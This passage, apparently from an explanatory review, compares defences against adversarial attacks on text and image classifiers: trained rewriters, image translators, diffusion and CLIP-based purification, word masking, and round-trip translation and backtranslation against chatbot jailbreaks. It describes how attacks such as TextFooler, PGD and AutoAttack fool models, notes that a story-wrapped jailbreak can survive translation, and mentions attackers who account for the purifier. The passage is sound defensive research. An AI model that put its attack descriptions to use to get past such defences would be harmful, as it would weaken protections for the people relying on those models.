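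The rewriter is a fine-tuned, 220-million-parameter version of T5, a general text-to-text language model. Gupta and colleagues put it in front of a classifier they had trained from BERT, an older language model, and tested the two together on four datasets, with a separate rewriter trained for each. SST-2 and MR contain film reviews to label as positive or negative, AGNews contains news stories to sort by topic, and MNLI contains sentence pairs to label by whether one sentence follows from the other. The attacks could make unlimited queries to the system. The table gives robust accuracy (in percent) without and with the rewriter.

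| Attack | What it changes | SST-2 | MR | AGNews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (used in training) | Words | 4.8 → 24.0 | 10.7 → 21.1 | 18.2 → 73.0 | 1.1 → 16.1 |
| PWWS | Words | 13.4 → 22.9 | 18.7 → 26.4 | 43.2 → 63.9 | 2.4 → 10.9 |
| TextBugger | Words and characters | 31.3 → 40.5 | 37.3 → 45.7 | 47.7 → 63.9 | 4.2 → 9.7 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 18.6 → 25.3 | 22.3 → 32.5 | 38.9 → 49.7 | 4.2 → 9.5 |
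| BAE | Words, chosen by a language model | 33.9 → 34.2 | 38.4 → 38.6 | 84.8 → 87.3 | 19.3 → 20.4 |

The rewriter helped against attacks it had not trained on, though usually by less. On SST-2, it raised accuracy by 19.2 points against TextFooler, which it had trained on, and by an average of 6.4 points against the other four attacks. Clean accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Adversarial training did worse, reaching only 5.7% accuracy against TextFooler on SST-2 and lowering clean accuracy by four points. Even with the rewriter, though, TextFooler still fooled the SST-2 classifier about three times in four.

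Of the attacks left out of training, DeepWordBug gave the more encouraging result. The rewriter gained between 5 and 11 points against it, even though DeepWordBug misspells words and TextFooler never does. T5 had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary English before Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned it, which may have helped it recognise misspellings as errors to correct.

This kind of generalisation did not extend well to BAE, which uses a language model to choose words that fit the context. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, BAE turns "The government made a quick decision" into "The doctor made a quick decision". They suggest that the rewriter did badly because BAE chooses its words by a different technique from TextFooler's. A more basic problem may also be that the altered sentence reads normally and nothing in it indicates that the original was about a government. No translator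 could reliably restore the original from that sentence alone, whatever its training pairs.

A rewriter can also protect classifiers that weren't used to make its training data. The SST-2 pairs came from TextFooler attacks on BERT. The rewriter trained on them also raised robust accuracy against TextFooler from 5.0% to 25.1% for RoBERTa, from 2.9% to 17.8% for DistilBERT and from 4.2% to 19.0% for ALBERT. All three are related to BERT, so a very different classifier might benefit less.

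### Which clean text to start from

Gupta and colleagues also applied the SST-2 rewriter to the other datasets without retraining it. The attack was always TextFooler, so this comparison separates the effect of the text from the effect of the attack.

| Dataset | No rewriter | Rewriter trained on SST-2 | Rewriter trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 18.2% | 30.8% | 73.0% |
| MNLI | 1.1% | 2.8% | 16.1% |
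| MR | 10.7% | 29.3% | 21.1% |

On AGNews, the film-review rewriter gained 12.6 points and the news rewriter gained 54.8. Both had learned to undo the same attack, so the difference comes from the text they were trained on (and from the larger number of examples in AGNews). A defender who trains on the right attack but the wrong kind of text can lose most of the benefit. For a chatbot, this would mean building the training pairs from text that resembles its real traffic, including the code, tables and foreign languages that users paste in.

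The MR result seems to contradict this, since a rewriter trained on another dataset, SST-2, beat the one trained on MR. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to size, as the SST-2 rewriter had about 67,000 training sentences and the MR rewriter about 10,000. Both datasets also draw on the same collection of Rotten Tomatoes film-review snippets, so the SST-2 rewriter may have seen some of MR's test sentences during training, which would inflate its score. The safest reading is that more training text helps if it is of a suitable kind.

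Where suitable text is scarce, the defender can start with artificial pairs, which can be made without a classifier or an attack. Gupta and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from Wikipedia, replaced 15% of the words at random with words of similar meaning or use, and trained the rewriter to restore the originals. This training alone raised robust accuracy against TextFooler on SST-2 from 4.8% to 9.6%. Training on real TextFooler pairs gave 24.0%, and training on Wikipedia pairs and then TextFooler pairs gave 26.5%. Random replacements are evidently a poor substitute for attacks that target the most harmful words, but they are a useful supplement because they are so easy to make.

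The size of the rewriter mattered more than the Wikipedia text. The next table shows robust accuracy on SST-2 for four versions of T5 trained on the same kind of pairs. The average covers all five attacks and would be 20.4% without a rewriter.

| Parameters | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | BAE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 11.3% | 17.5% | 33.6% | 21.9% |
| 220 million | 24.0% | 25.3% | 34.2% | 29.4% |
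| 770 million | 31.1% | 39.5% | 36.9% | 37.8% |
| 3 billion | 39.3% | 54.8% | 42.7% | 45.9% |

The smallest rewriter helped very little. The largest had robust accuracy 15 points higher than the second smallest against TextFooler and 29 points higher against DeepWordBug, which neither had trained on. So some of the apparent weakness in the training data may be due to the model. Even 3 billion parameters is small for a language model now, and a modern rewriter might do considerably better with the same pairs, but it would also be slower. The 220-million-parameter version already took 95 milliseconds per input, compared with 22 for a defence that retrained part of the classifier.

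### One image attack or several

ATINTER's developers never tried training it on more than one attack. *Versatile Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Image Recognition* (Zhang, Yao and Sakurai, 2024) and *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) both describe image translators trained on more than one. Each translator redraws an attacked photograph, and training penalises it when the result differs from the clean original in its pixels or in the features that a ready-made image network extracts. Training also penalises it when a second network, which trains alongside the translator, can tell the result from real clean photographs.

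Both studies used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and made attacked copies with six methods: FGSM, PGD, C&W, AutoAttack, BIM and MI-FGSM. The last two repeat FGSM in small steps, and MI-FGSM also carries momentum from one step to the next. The researchers trained a separate translator on each attack and another on all six. They kept a seventh attack, DeepFool, for testing only. It searches for the smallest change that causes a wrong answer, so its changes tend to be very small.

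These 2025 results are for the InceptionV3 classifier against two of the test attacks. Without a translator, its accuracy was 76.8% on clean photographs and under 1% against either attack.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 70.3% |
| BIM | 41.2% | 72.1% |
| PGD | 27.8% | 73.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 53.5% | 73.9% |
| C&W | 61.9% | 72.7% |
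| AutoAttack | 70.8% | 72.1% |
| All six | 70.4% | 72.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on several attacks works better than training on one. The AutoAttack column supports this insofar as a defender who trains on one attack may choose a poor one, and training on all six avoids that risk. But the combined translator had trained on AutoAttack, so that column doesn't show how it handles an unknown attack. On DeepFool, the only attack that was new to every translator, it scored 72.3%, while the six single-attack translators averaged 72.5%. In the 2024 study, the combined translator scored 80.3% on DeepFool, above the single-attack average of 76.3% but slightly below the 80.7% of the translator trained on AutoAttack alone.

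DeepFool is also an easy test. Every translator in the 2025 table recovered most of the classifier's clean accuracy, whichever attack it was trained on. In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues report 88.9% against DeepFool for a method that only resizes the photograph at random and uses no attack examples. The same method scored 21.3% against PGD. Success on a left-out attack means little if almost any disturbance of the image defeats that attack, so leaving out AutoAttack would have been more informative.

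Training on one strong attack may give most of the benefit of training on six. Averaged over all seven attacks, the translator trained on AutoAttack alone reached 68.2%, and the one trained on all six reached 69.3%. The combined translator was also more accurate on clean photographs (76.1% against 73.5%). However, it isn't obvious in advance which single attack to train on. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, yet the PGD translator did worst against it.

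In both studies, the researchers found that stronger attacks in training produced better translators, so they raised the limit on pixel changes to 16/255 for every attack except C&W, which uses a different limit. The test attacks in the table allowed much smaller changes, up to 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Training on larger changes is a sensible precaution for a defender, since an attacker may go somewhat beyond the expected strength, but testing on smaller ones makes the test easier. The researchers even found that saving an attacked image to a file and reloading it noticeably improved the classifier's accuracy, so they skipped that step in their tests to avoid weakening the attacks.

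The individual numbers need some caution for other reasons:

- The 2025 study describes 30 images from each of 1,000 classes, five for each attack, which makes 30,000. It gives the total as 18,000. The 2024 study used 18 images per class, which does make 18,000, so the later total is probably a leftover.
- The PGD translator's accuracy under AutoAttack is 27.8% in the 2025 study and 77.8% in the 2024 study. The later translators have a different architecture, but that seems unlikely to explain a 50-point drop when most other results changed far less.
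- The undefended classifier has exactly the same accuracy under all seven attacks in both studies, although its clean accuracy is 100% in one and 76.8% in the other.
- The attacks targeted the classifier alone and ignored the translator in front of it. An attacker who took the translator into account would probably do much better.

### More sources or more kinds of source

If six attacks are not clearly better than one strong attack, the defender needs another way to decide when to stop adding them. The best evidence on this comes from classifiers. In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares an image that fools a public model and hopes it will also fool the target. They collected 24 public models and 11 attack methods, which gives 264 combinations.

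They then trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against only four of the 264 attacks. All four used PGD, each with a public source model from a different group: models with ordinary training, models adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes, models adversarially trained against $\ell_2$ changes, and models trained to withstand image corruption. The classifier's robust accuracy was 90.3% on the worst of the attacks it had trained on and 88.6% on the worst of all 264. On ImageNet, with three sources, the drop was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%.

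Going from four source models (one of each kind) to 8, 12 or 24 (six of each kind) raised robust accuracy by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Leaving out a whole kind did far more harm. Robust accuracy fell by 28.5 points without the $\ell_2$ model and by 31.7 points without the corruption model, about a third of the classifier's robustness in each case.

A classifier trained only on attacks from the $\ell_2$ model had over 80% robust accuracy against attacks from the $\ell_\infty$ group, but training on attacks from an $\ell_\infty$ model gave little protection against attacks from the $\ell_2$ model. Sitawarin and colleagues chose their groups after finding that how a source model had been trained mattered more than its architecture. A defender could look for similar groups by training on one attack at a time and checking which other attacks this protects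 against.

This result has a narrow scope. All 264 attacks stay within the same limit on pixel changes, and Sitawarin and colleagues suspect the attacks are more alike than people had assumed. An attacker with full access to the classifier reduced its accuracy to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues also trained the classifier itself, not a translator, which may respond differently to extra sources. It still seems plausible that someone training a translator should look for a different kind of attack before adding another version of one already included.

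*Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (2021) describes a translator for handwritten digits that was first trained on two versions of PGD. The researchers then replaced one version with a spatial attack, which bends the image. This reduced error from 25.8% to 16.3% under a third kind of attack, which shifts brightness between nearby pixels and was not used to train either translator. Error under PGD rose from 1.9% to 3.7%, a worthwhile tradeoff for a defender worried about unknown attacks.

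### Making the pairs less tied to one attack

Choosing different attacks helps only if the defender can think of them. Researchers have also tried to change what the translator learns from whatever pairs it has.

Attacks can leave clues about the correct label in the training data. In the 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 89.6% of clean images, but on 94.6% of images that FGSM had attacked and the translator had restored. A translator that only undid the attack should not raise accuracy above the level for clean images. One possible explanation is *label leakage*. FGSM uses the true label to decide how to change each pixel, so the pattern of changes carries information about that label, and a translator could learn to use that information. This would not help against an attack that leaves a different pattern.

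Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, avoid the problem by making attacked copies without labels. They pass each clean image through a fixed image network and record its internal features. Then they add random noise to the image and adjust the pixels, step by step, to push its features as far as possible from those of the original:

$$\max_{x'} \; d\big(F(x), F(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x' \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

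Here $F$ gives the features and $d$ measures the distance between them. The attack changes the image only to move its features away from those of the original, without aiming at any particular wrong answer. The translator then learns to restore the original pixels and features, with a further penalty if a second network can tell its output from a real image.

Naseer and colleagues trained their translator on 25,000 unlabelled photographs from MS-COCO and tested it on a different collection. They compared it with an older translator, HGD, on attacks that neither had trained on. HGD did slightly better against plain FGSM, which succeeded 2.1% of the time against HGD and 3.2% against the new translator. The strongest attack in the comparison, which used several classifiers at once and varied the image as it searched, succeeded 82.6% of the time against HGD and 31.9% against the new translator.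 When Naseer and colleagues trained their translator on FGSM examples or random noise instead, it did worse against the stronger attacks.

The pairs have no labels, so the same translator can serve models with other tasks. Naseer and colleagues put it in front of an object detector without retraining it. The most harmful attack cut the detector's score from 59.9 to 8.1, and the translator raised it to 50.3. On clean images, the translator lowered the score from 59.9 to 54.4, which is a considerable loss if attacks are rare.

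They also considered an attacker who knows the training data and method but not the finished translator. This attacker trains a similar translator and attacks through it. These attacks succeeded 16% to 30% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 48% to 78% without a translator. An attacker who had the actual translator would be more dangerous.

*Attack-Invariant Features* instead keeps the ordinary attacks but tries to hide their identity from the translator. The translator's encoder compresses the attacked image into a list of features, and its decoder draws a clean image from them. During training, a separate network predicts from the features which attack produced the image, and the encoder learns to make it fail. With $K$ training attacks, the encoder succeeds when this network gives each attack a probability of $1/K$. The features then contain little information about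 the attack but, if training goes well, still enough about the image to redraw it.

If all the training attacks resemble one another, however, the encoder could, for example, remove the difference between two versions of PGD from its features and still fail on a bent image. The researchers therefore add a term that pulls the features for every attack towards the same standard normal distribution. Removing this term made the translator noticeably worse against the spatial attack.

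On CIFAR-10, the new translator and HGD were trained on the same two versions of PGD. Under one of those attacks, their error rates were almost equal, at 38.7% for the new translator and 39.4% for HGD. Under the brightness-shifting attack, which neither had seen, the new translator's error rate was 24.2% and HGD's was 37.7%. Hiding the attack's identity thus helped little against the known attack and more against this unknown one. The gain was smaller under AutoAttack, where the error rates were 38.9% and 42.3%.

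These attacks again targeted only the classifier. When a version of PGD attacked the translator and classifier together on handwritten digits, the error rate was 58.5%, compared with 1.3% when it attacked the classifier alone. Features that look the same for every training attack can evidently still change a lot under an attack designed to change them.

### Destroying the attack before repairing the image

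A third method damages every input at random before the translator sees it. If the damage destroys the attacker's pattern, the translator has less chance to learn it. Lin and colleagues combined this method with the FGSM fine-tuning mentioned earlier and tried three kinds of damage. The mildest blanks out random patches of the image. The second also adds random noise. The third repeats the noise and blanking with different patches until the patches have covered the whole image, and keeps only the pixels that the translator filled in.

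The next table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning for CIFAR-10 images. The attacks here targeted the classifier.

| Random damage | Clean | FGSM (used in training) | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank patches | 93.4% → 93.4% | 16.6% → 92.0% | 0.0% → 36.7% |
| Noise and blank patches | 84.2% → 90.0% | 55.1% → 89.8% | 70.9% → 84.6% |
| Noise and blanking of every part | 76.0% → 80.0% | 68.0% → 70.9% | 70.7% → 72.1% |

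With blank patches alone, fine-tuning on FGSM produced nearly perfect results against FGSM but poor ones against PGD, a gap of 55 points. Adding noise reduced the gap to five points. The third version had no gap, but it destroyed so much of each image that it did worse than the second on everything. A defender who tested only against FGSM would have thought the first version was the best of the three.

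The same fine-tuning examples therefore gave very different protection depending on how they were processed beforehand. Lin and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on clean images, which gave the highest clean accuracy, while attacked images gave the highest robust accuracy. Under a stronger version of PGD, which averages over the random damage and uses an $\ell_2$ limit, fine-tuning still raised the second version's robust accuracy, but only from 63.1% to 68.8%.

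They then tested the second version on three threat models, only one of which matched its FGSM training examples. Their comparison includes adversarially trained classifiers and DiffPure, which learns only from clean images.

| Defence | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
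| Classifier trained against all three | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% |
| DiffPure | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| Lin and colleagues' translator | 71.2% | 73.4% | 56.4% |

Both translators did much better than the classifier trained against all three threat models, but the fine-tuned translator beat DiffPure by only 1.2 to 2.5 points. Lin and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 test images, so those margins amount to 6 to 13 images and could easily be chance. Fine-tuning on attacks did improve their translator substantially, raising robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.6% to 72.9% in a related test on a different classifier. Fine-tuning may have made up for the translator's weaker model of what clean images look like. They also considered fine-tuning a diffusion model, but generating 1,000 images and training on them took 144 minutes, compared with 62 seconds for the simpler translator they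 used.

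## Training a translator on clean data alone

Paired training ties a translator to the attacks in its training data. To avoid this, the defender can train a model only on clean inputs, so that it learns what normal inputs look like, and then use it to move every incoming input towards normal ones. This should undo any attack that works by making an input slightly abnormal. The defender still has to decide which clean data to use and how far to move each input.

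### Diffusion purification step by step

The best-known translator of this kind for images is DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022), which uses a diffusion model already trained on clean photographs. It processes an incoming image $x_a$ in three steps.

1. Add noise up to a chosen time $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,\epsilon$$

2. Run the learned denoising process from $t$ back to 0. Each small step removes some of the noise and adds a little fresh randomness.
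3. Pass the result to the classifier.

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The factor $\alpha(t)$ falls from 1 at $t=0$, when the image is unchanged, to nearly 0 at $t=1$, when the image is almost entirely noise.

Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow more alike as $t$ increases. The KL divergence between them, which is zero for identical distributions, can only fall. The method's main attraction is that this proof assumes nothing about the attack. But the proof holds for any two distributions, so the same noise also makes photographs of cats harder to tell from photographs of dogs.

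### How much noise to add

An example shows why $t$ is hard to choose. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the attacker may change each one by up to 8/255 of that range, or 0.063. Suppose also that the photograph contains an edge where a cat is 0.3 brighter than the sofa behind it. DiffPure's first step shrinks both the attacker's change and the difference in brightness at the edge, then adds noise.

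| | $\alpha = 0.9$ (smaller $t$) | $\alpha = 0.4$ (larger $t$) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change left from the attack | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Brightness difference at the edge | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.32 | 0.77 |

At $\alpha = 0.9$, the noise is five times as large as the attack but only slightly larger than the edge. The edge runs across many pixels, so the diffusion model can probably still find it. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the noise is about 20 times as large as the attack and four times as large as the edge. The model then has to fill in much of the outline from what photographs usually contain, so the result may show a different animal.

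*Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measured this for DiffPure on ImageNet, using a PGD attack that averages over the random noise.

| $t$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% | 33.3 points |
| 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% | 24.6 points |
| 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% | 20.0 points |

Going from 0.2 to 0.3 is worthwhile because it raises robust accuracy by nearly eight points and lowers clean accuracy by only about one. Going from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers both. The attack does even less damage at 0.4 (last column), but the classifier gets so many more unattacked images wrong that robust accuracy still falls.

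Theory gives little help in finding the best value. Nie and colleagues prove that the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with $t$. For a CIFAR-10 image at $\alpha = 0.9$, the first term alone is at least 26, while an attack that changes every pixel value by the full 8/255 has a length of about 3.5. The theorem therefore allows the purified image to be much further from the original than the attacked image was.

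Defenders tune $t$ by trying attacks. Nie and colleagues used 0.1 against $\ell_\infty$ changes on CIFAR-10 and 0.075 against $\ell_2$ changes, found 0.15 best against a spatial attack, and chose 0.125 for a test that included all three kinds. On photographs of faces, with $\ell_\infty$ changes twice as large, 0.5 worked slightly better than 0.4. The diffusion model needs no attack examples, but choosing $t$ still requires an assumption about how strong the attack will be. In *Adversarial defense based on distribution transfer*, Chen, Yan and Dong (2023) kept the amount of noise fixed and made the attack stronger. Their diffusion defence worked well until the changes reached a size of about 0.1, then deteriorated quickly.

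Randomness in the denoising steps also affects robustness, even when the clean data stays the same. With the same diffusion model and the same $t$, Nie and colleagues got 70.64% robust accuracy from random denoising and 39.86% from a version with no randomness after the first step, although the second version had slightly higher clean accuracy. Later attacks handled the randomness better, so the true advantage may be smaller.

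The type of generative model also matters. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with other image generators for defending a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces. With NVAE, clean accuracy was 99.43% but robust accuracy was zero, probably because NVAE reproduced the attack along with the face. The best alternative to DiffPure reached 75.00% robust accuracy, compared with 90.63% for DiffPure, and both had clean accuracy close to 94%. A defender therefore needs a model that reproduces what normal images have in common and little else.

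### Noise where the classifier looks

Pei and colleagues use two values of $t$, because a single value would have to suit the whole image. They first run the classifier and record which regions produce strong activity inside it, on the theory that changes to those regions do the most harm. They add heavy noise to these regions ($t=0.4$ on ImageNet) and light noise to the rest ($t=0.2$). The diffusion model repairs the heavily noised regions first, using the rest of the image as context, until the noise is equally light everywhere. It then denoises the whole image in the ordinary way.

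On ImageNet, this gave 74.51% clean accuracy and 60.06% robust accuracy, the latter about 12 points higher than DiffPure at its best setting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 63.6% to 80.45% under AutoAttack but only from 56.84% to 59.38% under PGD. The method is less independent of the classifier than DiffPure, because it finds the important regions by running the classifier on an image that may already have been attacked. An attacker could in principle try to draw the heavy noise to the wrong place.

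*NADD* pursues the same goal by seeking a way to add more noise without losing as much of the picture. It argues that this trade-off keeps existing purifiers from resisting stronger attacks.

### CLIPure

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) leaves the pixels unchanged and uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP turns an image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions close together. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

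CLIPure adds a stage before this comparison. It measures how similar the incoming image's embedding is to the embedding of "a photo of a", a caption with the class name left out, and uses this similarity as a rough score for how normal the image is. It then changes the direction of the image's embedding in small steps to raise the score, and classifies the result. This requires no further training. A second version replaces the similarity score with a diffusion model of CLIP embeddings, but it did slightly worse.

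CLIP's comparisons depend only on an embedding's direction, so CLIPure ignores length during the correction. When Zhang, Bi and colleagues let the length vary, they struggled to get more than 10% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

Their ImageNet results, under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255, include a version of DiffPure built on part of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
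|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a defence | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| DiffPure | 71.2% | 44.4% |
| DiffPure with the DALL-E 2 decoder | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| CLIPure, similarity version | 76.3% | 72.6% |

CLIPure is also fast, taking 1.14 times as long as CLIP alone. DiffPure takes about 6,000 times as long as CLIP, or 2.2 seconds for one small CIFAR-10 image, which would be too slow for many uses however accurate it was.

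A robust accuracy within four points of clean accuracy is unusual enough to treat with some caution, especially since later tests lowered the figures for DiffPure. *MANI-Pure* (2025), which proposes a rival purifier, reports worse results for CLIPure on CIFAR-10. With a weaker version of CLIP, CLIPure lowered clean accuracy from 78.32% to 68.95%. Its robust accuracy was 64.26% under AutoAttack and 59.18% under BPDA, an attack that approximates gradients it cannot compute directly. DiffPure scored 65.62% and 66.01% on the same two tests, and MANI-Pure scored 69.43% and 69.53%. CLIPure's advantage over other purifiers seems to depend heavily on having a good CLIP model.

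### Matching the classifier's training data

A translator that learns only from clean data depends heavily on the choice of that data. Developers usually choose a diffusion model trained on the same dataset as the classifier, such as CIFAR-10 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) tested mismatched datasets by swapping the diffusion models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and attacking the classifier with AutoAttack.

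| Images to classify | DiffPure's training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 89.58% | 89.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.50% | 69.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 61.98% | 61.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.00% | 40.00% |

Robust accuracy fell by about 20 points in both directions, even though the two datasets are closely related. Chen and Lu conclude that diffusion purifiers transfer poorly. However, clean accuracy rose after the swap, almost to the level of a classifier with no purifier (94.78% and 81.66%). If the mismatched models had pushed photographs towards the wrong kind of image, clean accuracy should have fallen. A smaller $t$ would also raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, so the mismatched models may just have changed the images less. The experiment is good evidence that a swap can weaken the defence, but it does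 not show why.

Chen and Lu's own translator, MAEP, learns from pairs of attacked and clean images. It lost only 4.0 points of robust accuracy when trained on CIFAR-100 and used on CIFAR-10, and 7.5 points in the other direction. After training on CIFAR-10 alone, it reached 70.62% robust accuracy on ImageNet, above the 67.11% they list for a DiffPure model trained on ImageNet. A translator that learns to recognise an attack's pattern may depend less on what the photographs show than one that must model clean photographs. All these attacks targeted only the classifier, and an attacker who also accounted for the translator could change the ranking.

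A classifier and a diffusion model trained on the same dataset may still differ in which images they treat as normal. Developers usually train classifiers on altered copies of each photograph, with shifted colours or a slight rotation, so that the classifier learns to ignore such differences. They tend to leave these copies out when training a diffusion model, because it would then generate unnatural pictures. The classifier therefore accepts some images that the diffusion model treats as abnormal and alters unnecessarily.

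To measure the effect, Chen and Lu recoloured ImageNet photographs to match the colour styles of other photographs. The diffusion purifiers lost roughly twice as much accuracy as MAEP. Nie and colleagues had already listed sensitivity to colour and slowness as DiffPure's two main limitations. A defender could try adding recoloured images to the diffusion model's training data, since a purifier's output doesn't have to look good. But this would also widen the range of images that the model leaves unchanged, possibly including some attacked ones.

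Purification can also help with other kinds of unusual image. Chen and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on the original clean data and steered its denoising with the protected classifier's output. This raised accuracy by an average of 12.7 points on CIFAR-10 images damaged by noise, blur, compression and the like. One classifier's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 86.7% under Gaussian noise, which makes sense because the diffusion model was trained to remove noise. The same classifier gained only 3.7 points on JPEG-compressed images, where there is less for a denoiser to remove.

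### Using a broad model instead

A general image generator can be a poor purifier for a defender who has no matching diffusion model. With DALL-E 2, which was trained on a huge variety of pictures, clean accuracy fell to 31.2%, as the table above shows. This doesn't show that the broad training data caused the drop, because DALL-E 2's decoder also has a different design. Zhang, Bi and colleagues suggest that its somewhat lower image quality may explain similar results with another purification method.

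CLIPure uses very broad data and works much better. One reason may be that CLIP is both the purifier and the classifier, so both use the same standard for what a normal image is. This approach provides both variety and a good match, but only for a defender willing to use CLIP as the classifier.

Even training on 400 million images does not protect all kinds of images equally well. In tests on other datasets, CLIPure's best robust accuracy was 99.4% on STL10, which contains everyday animals and vehicles, but 48.4% on satellite images from EuroSAT and 26.1% on FGVC, where the task is to tell aircraft models apart. Much of the difference probably comes from CLIP itself, because purifying an image cannot help if CLIP would misclassify the clean version. A defender with specialised images should therefore check clean accuracy on them before considering robustness.

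For some data, no suitable generator exists and there are too few examples to train one. In *OTAD*, Gai, Wang and Zhang (2024) give the example of single-cell gene expression data, where datasets are small and often have missing values. They conclude that purification may not work as a general method, though they offer no measurements to support this. Their own defence does not use a generator. It finds the training examples nearest to the input and computes an answer that fits them and cannot change abruptly when the input changes a little. Chen and Lu similarly argue that training a good diffusion model for every new dataset is often impractical.

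### How much clean data, and how carefully chosen

There is little direct evidence on how much clean data a purifier needs. The nearest large study concerns classifiers. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (September 2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues tested 36 existing image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They shifted colours, laid geometric patterns over the photographs, moved objects onto new backgrounds, added blur and noise, and substituted drawings and paintings. They did not use gradient attacks.

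Across the 36 models, each tenfold increase in training images went with a fall of 3.2 points in attack success rate. Larger training sets usually go with larger models, however, so some of this may be due to model size. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two, the fitted relationship was

$$\text{attack success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

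A tenfold increase in data alone lowers the success rate by less than half a point, while a tenfold increase in model size lowers it by 12.5 points. If results from classifiers carry over to translators, a defender with a fixed budget would do better to enlarge the model than to add data.

The choice of images seems to matter more than their number. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had an average attack success rate of 10.3%. The SigLIP models came close, but with about 155 times as much data. These models also differ in size and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore looked at four CLIP models of similar size.

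| Training images | Average attack success rate | Under the heaviest circle pattern |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, 400 million | 27.1% | 83.0% |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion | 24.3% | 77.3% |
| DFN, 2 billion, filtered for quality | 24.0% | 87.7% |
| Two web collections combined, 2 billion | 18.5% | 69.8% |

Of the two MetaCLIP models, the one trained on six times as much data had an average under three points lower. The model trained on the filtered DFN set resisted colour changes better than either MetaCLIP model, but it did worst when a heavy pattern of circles covered the picture. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the quality filter may have removed photographs of partly hidden objects. The model trained on two combined collections did best overall, but it belongs to the EVA-02 family, whose image encoder also started training differently.

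The DFN result suggests a risk in training a translator only on sharp, well-composed photographs. The translator would learn a narrow range of normal images, and might then "repair" a dark or cluttered photograph that the classifier could have handled. This is an inference from classifiers, but it agrees with what Chen and Lu found for colour.

### Masking and refilling words

A defender can hide some of the words in a text at random and have a language model fill the gaps. This is the nearest equivalent to adding a little noise to every pixel of an image, which has no direct counterpart in text because a word is either changed or not. BERT suits the task well because its original training consisted largely of filling in missing words in ordinary text. The defender makes several refilled copies of each input, runs the classifier on all of them and combines the predictions.

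The share of words hidden plays the same role as $t$. Suppose an attacker has replaced three words in a 20-word film review, and the defence hides each word with a probability of 30%. The defence then has a 66% chance of hiding at least one of the three, but only a 3% chance of hiding them all. Hiding 60% of the words raises these chances to 94% and 22%, but leaves only about eight words from which to reconstruct the review. The defence may also hide the "not" in "not worth watching", which BERT could easily replace with "well". Combining several copies reduces this risk but requires running both models several times.

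In Gupta and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia sentences, the rewriter gained far less from learning to restore randomly replaced words than from training on real attacks. A larger language model might narrow the gap, but training on clean text alone seems less effective here than training on clean photographs is for DiffPure, perhaps because replacing a word can still leave a normal sentence.

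### Round-trip translation and backtranslation

Round-trip translation sends a prompt through one or more other languages and back into English. The translation system is trained on ordinary texts and their translations, so it tends to keep the meaning and replace the wording. This can remove misspellings, odd synonyms and strings of meaningless characters that an attacker added to confuse the protected model. Using more languages changes the wording further, but also makes it more likely that some of the meaning is lost.

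Translation mainly causes problems for requests where the exact words matter. If a user asks a chatbot to find the spelling mistakes in a paragraph, the translator may correct them before the chatbot reads it. It could similarly alter program code, poetry and quotations. But it can leave intact a jailbreak that hides a forbidden request in a story, because the story is part of the meaning.

Backtranslation, despite its name, involves no foreign language. It infers a prompt from the chatbot's reply, as follows:

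1. The chatbot answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the process ends there.
2. A language model reads only the answer and writes a prompt that could have produced it.
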